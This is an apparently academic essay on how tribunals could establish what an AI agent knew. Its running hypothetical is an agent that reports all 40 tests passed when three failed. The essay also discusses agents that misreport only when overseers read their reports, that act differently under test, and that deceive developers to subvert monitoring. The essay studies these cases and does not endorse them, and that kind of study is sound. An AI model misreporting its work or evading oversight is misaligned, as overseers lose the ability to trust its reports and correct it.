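An accurate probe shows that a state carries information, but not that the model uses it. If the model doesn't use it, the state is like the unused map. Exchanging "soccer" for "rugby" is better evidence of use, because it shows that the model's output depends on the state.

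### Where the labels come from

Training or testing a lie detector requires examples sorted into lies and honest statements, and a false statement is a lie only if the model believed otherwise. Smith and colleagues, who adopt a predictive view of belief like Dennett's, argue that the difficulty of sorting these examples is the main obstacle to progress. An interpreter can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety and work out its beliefs from its behaviour. With a language model, the interpreter is unsure of the desires too, and has little evidence besides what the model says unless the model is an agent that also acts.

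Training a belief into a model would not avoid the difficulty, because researchers would still have to check whether the training had worked. Smith and colleagues point out that they would check this as they would with any other model, mainly by asking it questions.

The studies of probes all depend on attributions of this kind. For von Klinski and colleagues, a model's default belief is whatever it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, which is the same rule that MASK uses. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on questions that the model already answered correctly. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute a belief to a model if its context contains clear evidence for the belief, if the model states the belief once they remove some pressure to deny it, or if the model has learned to predict a body of text that it could not have predicted well without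 acquiring the belief. All of these rules attribute beliefs without first identifying an inner state. If a probe regularly disagreed with the resulting labels, the researchers would conclude that the probe was bad.

Hollinsworth and colleagues give a software tool's result as an example of clear evidence in the context. In the case of the 40 tests, the agent's context contained three results that recorded failures, so by their rule the agent believed that three tests had failed and lied in its report. That is a reasonable assumption about a capable model in a short conversation, but it does not allow for an agent that has lost track of the results. If any of the training examples were really lapses, the probe has been trained to classify them as lies. A tribunal that used the probe to decide between a lie and a lapse might only be repeating the assumption used to label those examples.

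A probe that could distinguish agents that lied from agents that had lost track would need examples of both. To collect them, researchers would have to tell the agents apart, perhaps by asking each one a neutral question straight after its report or by seeing whether it returned to the failed tests when it had time. This reliance on behavior fits the view of Cappelen and Dever, who deny that internal mechanisms can reveal a model's mental states.

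A probe could still settle cases that behaviour leaves open, as the blood test does for measles. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probe mostly on statements that contradicted something in the context, and it also detected lies about hidden goals, for which the labels came from the models' training. When a probe trained using one way of attributing beliefs gives results that match another way, that is some reason to think that both pick out something real.

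But doctors also know what the measles virus is and how it causes a rash. Nobody has a comparable account of why all lies should leave the same trace in a model's activations. Smith and colleagues expect that simple, reflex-like deception works by various separate mechanisms. They also mention a version of Block's machine in which some of the stored answers might count as lies by an outside standard, but there would be no pattern inside for a probe to find.

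### A result that would divide the two sides

A representationalist can describe these experiments as discoveries of hidden beliefs. On that description, the model believed that it had the goal but denied it, or represented the sum as seven while writing about a painting. An interpretivist can describe them as discoveries about what the models would have said or done in other circumstances, and neither description predicts anything the other rules out.

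To separate them, researchers would need an inner state that did everything a belief does inside a system but made no difference to the system's behaviour in any circumstances. Suppose that in most copies of the agent, recording three failures produces a state that leads the copy to mention the failures if asked. In one faulty copy, the same state forms and combines with a record that 40 tests ran to produce the state that normally goes with thinking that 37 passed. But a fault later in the processing prevents both states from affecting anything the copy could say or do.

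Fodor would say that this copy believes that three tests failed. Dennett would say that it doesn't, because attributing the belief wouldn't help anyone predict what the copy does. Davidson's interpreter would find no evidence of the belief either. Lewis would agree with Fodor, because the copy is like his defective calculator, which still has the number in its register. The copy may or may not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, depending on whether drawing an inner conclusion counts as using a state.

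Even this result would not prove any of them wrong, since they could all accept what the researchers had found and disagree only about whether it was a belief. But it would show that looking inside a model can reveal something that its behaviour cannot. No experiment so far has produced such a result, and the methods used make one unlikely. The Jacobian lens identifies states by what they would lead a model to say, and researchers judge their probes by how well the results match attributions based largely on what models have said or read. Researchers could search for inner states without relying on what models say or read, but it is hard to see how they would then recognise one as the belief that three tests had failed.

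## Could a tribunal be right about an AI's knowledge without looking inside it?

A tribunal is unlikely ever to face an agent whose inner states make no difference to anything it could say or do. It will usually have a log, a report and some witnesses. The developer of the agent that ran the 40 tests may object that nobody can decide what the agent knew without examining its internal workings. An interpretivist could reply with this argument:

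1. The best interpretation of a certain evidence base fixes what a system believes.
2. The system's inner states are not part of that base.
3. The tribunal had everything in the base that bears on whether the agent believed, when it reported, that three tests had failed.
4. The tribunal's finding about that belief matches the best interpretation.
5. So the finding is correct, although the tribunal made no inquiry into the agent's inner states.

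Steps 1 and 4 are enough to make the finding correct. If the best interpretation fixes the belief and the finding matches it, the finding is correct even if the tribunal tossed a coin. A coin toss could also give the right answer if beliefs are inner states, so everyone should accept that a tribunal could be right without looking inside the AI. Steps 2 and 3 are meant to show that the tribunal could be right by more than luck, because it left out nothing that mattered.

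A representationalist will reject step 1. Some interpretivists will reject step 2, since Lewis would count facts about the agent's internal states and Williams requires a believer to have suitable internal states. Dennett comes closest to accepting both steps. Davidson would add the agent's history with its words to the base. Duff's account of intention would support a similar argument about human defendants.

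To find that the agent knew three tests had failed, the tribunal must also establish that they did fail, which it can check by having someone rerun them on the same software. It must also rule out luck. The agent would have been right by luck if it had ignored its results and believed that three tests had failed only because an old message said that three usually do. To check for this, investigators can ask what the agent would have believed if five tests had failed. If it would have believed that five had failed, its belief probably came from the results.

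### Three changes to the facts

Suppose a separate program ran the tests and wrote the log, but a fault kept the log from reaching the agent. The agent received only a message that the run had finished. The tribunal sees the same log and report as before, and may well conclude that the agent lied. It would be wrong, because nothing had led the agent to believe that any test had failed.

The tribunal would have made this mistake because it lacked part of the evidence base, not because it ignored inner states. The base includes what reaches a system from outside, like the light and sound that reach Lewis's Karl. Step 3 is false here because the tribunal didn't have all of that evidence. An engineer could supply the missing part from records of what passed between the two programs, without examining any of the agent's calculations.

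It can be unclear what counts as the inside of an AI system. The log might be inside the product that the company sells but outside the model that writes the reports. Courts face a similar problem with companies. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) notes that courts sometimes hold a company guilty by adding together what several employees knew, and calls this an explicit legal fiction. A tribunal could likewise add the test program's record to the agent's report and hold that the product knew. That may be a sensible way to decide who pays, but nothing the product did took account of the failures, so the best interpretation of the whole product would not attribute the belief to it either.

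Now suppose that the results did reach the agent, and that it names the three failed tests when it sees no sign that an overseer will read its report, but otherwise says that everything passed. If the tribunal's file contained only reports that overseers had read, the tribunal could easily conclude that the agent is bad at keeping track of results. The other reports would correct this mistake, since an agent that can name the failures has evidently kept track of them.

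Investigators would first have to exclude an innocent explanation: overseers may always send long extra instructions that cause the agent to lose track. They could check by sending the instructions without the overseers. Again, the tribunal would have gone wrong by treating some of the agent's dispositions as all of them, and it could have done better without looking inside the agent.

In a third version, a stored script adds "All 40 tests passed" at the end of every run. The agent didn't choose that sentence, so it didn't lie, and the report isn't evidence of what it believed. It may still have believed that three tests had failed, and might have said so if asked. A tribunal could therefore be right that the agent knew about the failures but wrong that it lied. Investigators could discover the script from outside by making all 40 tests fail and seeing that the sentence still appears.

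They could not discover it this way if the script covered everything the agent might ever say or do, as in Block's machine. Anyone who denies that such a system has beliefs must accept that inner facts can rule out an attribution, and so can't accept step 2 as it stands. A revised version would exclude inner states from the base unless they showed that the system was the kind that could not have beliefs. The tribunal would then assume, without checking, that the agent was not that kind of system, as juries assume about defendants. The assumption is very safe, because nobody could store that many replies, but the finding would be correct only if the assumption was true.

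### Running the agent again

Step 3 is the hardest to satisfy in practice. A trial record contains evidence of what happened, such as log entries, messages and testimony. An interpretivist who counts dispositions also needs to know what would have happened, for instance whether the agent would have mentioned the failures to an overseer who asked. With a human, it is usually too late to find out. For example, we can't put Byrne's walker back in the field before he forgot the rabbit and send a hunter to meet him.

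Investigators can often do something like this with an AI agent. Beckmann and Butlin report that a model that processes the same transcript again usually recomputes its intermediate results with almost no change. Anyone who has the model and the full transcript can therefore restore a copy of the agent to the point just before it wrote its report. They can ask that copy whether any test failed, and give another copy an extra hour to see whether it returns to the three tests. Unlike a human witness, each new copy has no memory of the questions already asked.

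One limit of re-running is that language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose seven in ten copies started from the disputed moment mention the failures if asked, and three in ten say there were none. The tribunal could measure this tendency more precisely by running more copies, but it still would not know whether a tendency of that strength amounts to belief.

A tribunal can also go wrong by relying on how often the agent keeps track across all runs. In an invented example, investigators run the whole task 1,000 times, with the same three tests failing each time. After each report, they ask the copy whether any test failed. In 940 runs the copy mentions the failures, and in 60 it doesn't. The tribunal is judging a run that ended in a false report, so the relevant rate is the one among false reports. If all 60 copies that had lost track reported success, and so did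 20 of the others, then 60 of the 80 false reports came from copies that had lost track. On this evidence alone, there is a 75% chance that the agent had lost track, even though it loses track in only 6% of runs.

The version that wrote the report may also be gone, because companies retire models and change their instructions and tools. A newer version's behaviour is some evidence of what the old one would have done, but it is evidence from a different system. Gervais and Nay suggest that regulators could require developers to keep logs, record which version was running and review incidents afterwards. If a defendant controlled a system but can't reconstruct what it did, they would also let courts draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have counted against the defendant. This gives companies a good reason to keep records, but if a company lost its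 records in a fire, their absence doesn't make it any more likely that the agent knew.

The most serious limit is that an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. The agent that misreports only when watched might treat the investigators' questions as another kind of watching. A thousand re-runs would then only show the tribunal more of the behaviour it had already seen. Investigators can disguise their questions as ordinary work, but they may not be able to tell whether the disguise has worked.

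### Internal evidence about outward dispositions

The trial judge in *R v Moloney* told the jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and see what he intended. Investigators can look inside an AI agent, though they may not understand what they find. Step 2 gives them no reason not to look. It denies that belief consists in inner states, but those states can still be evidence of belief, just as a shadow on an X-ray is evidence of a fracture.

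The 80 false reports show how this could help. Suppose the developer had saved the agent's activations from the disputed run. Investigators train a probe on other re-runs to predict whether a copy will mention the failures when asked. Among the 80 copies that reported success, the probe flags 18 of the 20 that had kept track of the failures and wrongly flags 6 of the 60 that hadn't. If it also flags the original agent, the chance that the agent had kept track rises from 25% to 75%, because 18 of the 24 flagged copies had.

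The tribunal would have changed its mind about the agent but kept its theory of belief. It could still hold that the belief consists in what the agent would have said and done, because the probe is evidence of that. A representationalist would describe the result differently but should usually reach the same finding.

The probe would repeat any mistakes in its training labels, which could be wrong if, for instance, some copies had kept track of the failures but hid this when asked. A probe that works on re-runs also might not work on the original, particularly if nobody managed to reproduce the conditions under which the original ran. Still, interpretivism doesn't justify refusing to consider internal evidence at all, and a tribunal that refused would sometimes be wrong when it could have been right.

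### Final, justified and correct

Suppose the tribunal finds that the agent knew, the time for appealing runs out, and a year later an engineer discovers that the log never reached the agent. The finding is final, and it may have been justified if the tribunal carefully weighed all the evidence it could reasonably get. But it was incorrect, because it did not match the best interpretation of what the agent had received and was disposed to do. A finding can also be correct but unjustified. For example, a tribunal might correctly find that an agent lied, but only because the tribunal assumes that all AI agents lie.

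It is a further claim that a finding could be correct because the tribunal made it. Hart's game of "scorer's discretion" shows most clearly what that would involve. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he first describes the game without a scorer, when the players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. Once they have a scorer whose rulings are final, their own statements no longer affect the result. But Hart points out that the players are still applying the scoring rule, and that a conscientious scorer is applying it too.

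Hart says it would therefore be absurd to treat a player's statement of the score as a prediction of the scorer's ruling. A drunken scorer may record a run when the batsman never moved. The run will count, but a player who says that the batsman didn't score has applied the rule correctly. In the game of "scorer's discretion", players could only predict the rulings, and it would make no sense to ask whether the scorer had got one right.

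Outside investigators of AI systems are in the position of Hart's players. Suppose an independent laboratory studies how the agent behaved and concludes that it misreported the results because it wanted to please its overseers. This attribution of motive would have no legal force, but it would be a claim about the agent, not a forecast of what a court would say. If a court later found a different motive, its finding would be final but could be mistaken.

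Hart was discussing rulings on what the law is, whereas a finding about belief is a finding of fact. His comparison with a scorer works at least as well for facts, because people attributed beliefs to each other long before there were tribunals, just as players kept score before they had a scorer. Hart accepts that any scoring rule has a core of settled meaning, which the scorer must follow, and unclear edges, where he has to choose. A tribunal may likewise have some freedom in deciding whether an agent that would mention the failures seven times in ten believes they happened, but it has no such freedom if the agent never received the results.

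Hart adds that a game can survive some plainly wrong rulings, but not too many. If the scorer regularly ignores the rule and the players accept it, they are no longer playing cricket. Similarly, if tribunals regularly found that parties knew things regardless of what they had seen or heard, "knew" in a judgment would come to mean something else.

*Final But Not Infallible* describes a puzzle that the legal scholar D. W. P. Ruiter found in Searle's account of rulings. For Searle, a ruling both represents a state of affairs and brings it about, so a judge who wrongly declares a man guilty seems to make the declaration true. The article's solution is to separate two discussions. The verdict ends the dispute between the parties, and from then on the man counts as guilty. But the judge also owes the parties reasons, and in that discussion the verdict is a claim that may be false. The puzzle is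 easier to solve for "knew" than for "guilty", because guilt is partly a status that a court can confer, whereas a court can only decide that someone will be treated as having known something.

In *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality* (2016), Andrej Kristan argues that Hart's distinction between final and infallible decisions leads to a contradiction, because if a final decision can be legally wrong, it is sometimes legally correct to do what is not legally correct. An example is a bailiff who collects damages under a mistaken judgment. The obvious reply is that the bailiff acted correctly and the court did not, so there is no contradiction. Kristan considers three ways out: rejecting a premise, separating two meanings, or resolving the conflict between the norms. He concludes that none of them supports the view that final decisions can be legally wrong.

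In *Another way to meet Hart's challenge*, Kristan (2018) argues instead that anyone who decides a case presupposes that the decision agrees with authoritative legal sources. On his account, a critic of a final decision challenges this presupposition but does not show that the decision was legally wrong, because final decisions cannot be legally wrong. The reply about the bailiff still seems good, since two different people did two different things. But even if Kristan is right, little changes for the tribunal. His claim is about error in law, and whether the agent believed that three tests had failed is not a question of law, so a finding that cannot be legally wrong could still describe the agent wrongly.

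Appeals are hard to understand if findings make themselves true. Baseball's real rules allow appeals. According to Baseball Rules Academy's *9.01 Official Scorer (General Rules)*, the official scorer may not make a decision that conflicts with the scoring rules. A major-league player or club has 72 hours to ask for a review of a final call. The league's Chief Baseball Officer can then watch the video and change the call if it was clearly erroneous, and after that nobody can change it. There would be no point in watching the video if the scorer's call had settled what happened on the field.

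A court that admits fresh evidence does the same kind of thing. If the engineer makes her discovery in time, the appeal court will ask whether the results had reached the agent when it wrote its report. If the first tribunal's finding had made it true that the agent knew, her evidence could not show that the tribunal was mistaken. It could only give the appeal court a reason to make something else true by issuing a different finding.

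The problem remains if only the last court's finding makes itself true. There would then be no fact about what the agent knew until the appeals ran out, so neither the first tribunal nor the last court would have had anything to find. Hart also points out that appeals have to end somewhere, with people who can make the same mistakes as everyone before them.

Appeals therefore presuppose a standard that does not depend on the ruling. They don't settle whether that standard is an inner state or the best interpretation, since either would do. The whole practice could also rest on a false presupposition, though anyone who thinks it does should explain why courts consider fresh evidence.

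### Laws that avoid the question

Legislators could make an AI agent's knowledge irrelevant. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin start from the view that present AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depended on intention, people might escape it by using AI. Ayres and Balkin would instead apply objective standards. A court could presume that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could impose a duty of reasonable care or strict liability, which does not depend on fault. In every case, the duties would fall on the people and companies who design, deploy and use the system.

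Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. A public figure who sues for libel in the United States has to prove "actual malice", which nobody can show in a language model. They would compare a model's false statement about someone to a defective product rather than to a reckless journalist's work. In the case of the 40 tests, a tribunal would ask whether the developer had taken reasonable steps to prevent false reports, such as automatically checking each report against the log. The agent's inner states would matter only if a reasonable developer would have monitored them.

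This is probably the best way to decide who should pay for the damage. It is less useful to someone who wants to know whether the agent lied, perhaps because other companies are still running copies of it. Presuming that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its report would mean treating a lapse the same way as a lie.

Gervais and Nay keep the concept of intent but define it by what it does in law. They cite *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man claimed he was joking when he agreed to sell his farm. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed agreement, whatever he privately intended. They infer that a court should ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional is justified for a particular legal purpose, without having to decide whether the system really has intentions. The court should then attribute that conduct to the people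 or companies responsible. Gervais and Nay reject criminal guilt for the system itself, since nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it.

To show that AI behaviour can meet the criteria by which courts infer intent, they report two experiments. In one, an agent had to build a piece of software while the researchers introduced faults such as missing components and corrupted settings. Over 50 trials it often changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the other, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They invented budget limits and other constraints that were not in their instructions. (An AI system, Claude Code, set up and ran the experiments and made the first evaluation of the results, with little human steering, so it would be worth having someone else repeat them.)

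An interpretivist would regard this as relevant evidence, because an agent that keeps changing its methods but not its goal is easier to predict if we attribute the goal to it. But Gervais and Nay would have courts consider five factors: how independently a system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. Only some of these concern what the system is trying to do. An agent's mistakes are more dangerous in a hospital than in a games company, but that doesn't make its beliefs any firmer. Nor does an agent have more intentions because nobody can explain how it works.

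A finding based on all five factors would therefore be a ruling about responsibility. The tribunal could make a good ruling of this kind without looking inside the agent. But the ruling would not be correct or incorrect in the way step 4 requires, because the tribunal would not be trying to match the best interpretation of the agent.

Some acts are offences only when done for a certain reason, which makes the question of intent harder to avoid. American law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade goes through. Honest traders also cancel many orders, so a high cancellation rate does not prove that a trading program is spoofing. A court could use a definition of intent that applies to algorithms. Under one such definition, a program directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, estimates that its action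 could bring the result about, and aims at the result. It aims at the result if it would have acted differently had its action been unable to produce that result.

Re-running the agent could test whether it was trying to deceive its overseers. Just before some copies report, investigators could tell them that the overseers have already seen every result. This message would have to avoid mentioning failures, since that might remind a copy that had lost track of them. If these copies reported the failures while copies that weren't told this still reported success, that would suggest the false report was meant to deceive. If both groups reported success equally often, a lapse or a fixed habit would be more likely.

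The condition about the program's own estimate is harder to apply. Some programs calculate how likely each result is, and engineers can read the numbers. Others learn which actions work without predicting their effects. The definition would not specify whether a court must find an estimate inside the program, as a representationalist might insist, or could accept that the program behaves as if it had made one.

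California has already enacted a provision that could raise the same question. Under SB 53, which became law in September 2025, developers of the most powerful AI models, known as frontier models, report what the law calls critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, these include a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that the model must do so in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists civil penalties for breaking the law, so a disagreement about what counts as an incident could end up in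 court.

Three failed tests on ordinary software would hardly ever qualify. But if the 40 tests had checked the system that monitors a frontier model, and the model had reported that they all passed, the developer might have to decide whether the model had used a deceptive technique or had lost track of the results. The definition doesn't use the words "knew" or "intended", though it is hard to see how a model could use a technique to subvert something without aiming to. A developer could take the provision to cover any pattern of behaviour that works like deception, such as false reports that appear mainly when they would weaken the monitoring. Evidence about the model's dispositions might then be enough. If the provision also requires the model to represent the truth it conceals, the developer would have to look inside the model.

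A developer could investigate by re-running the model in tests designed to make it deceive. Under the exception for evaluations, any false reports the model makes in those tests are not critical safety incidents, but they could still be good evidence of whether the original report was one.
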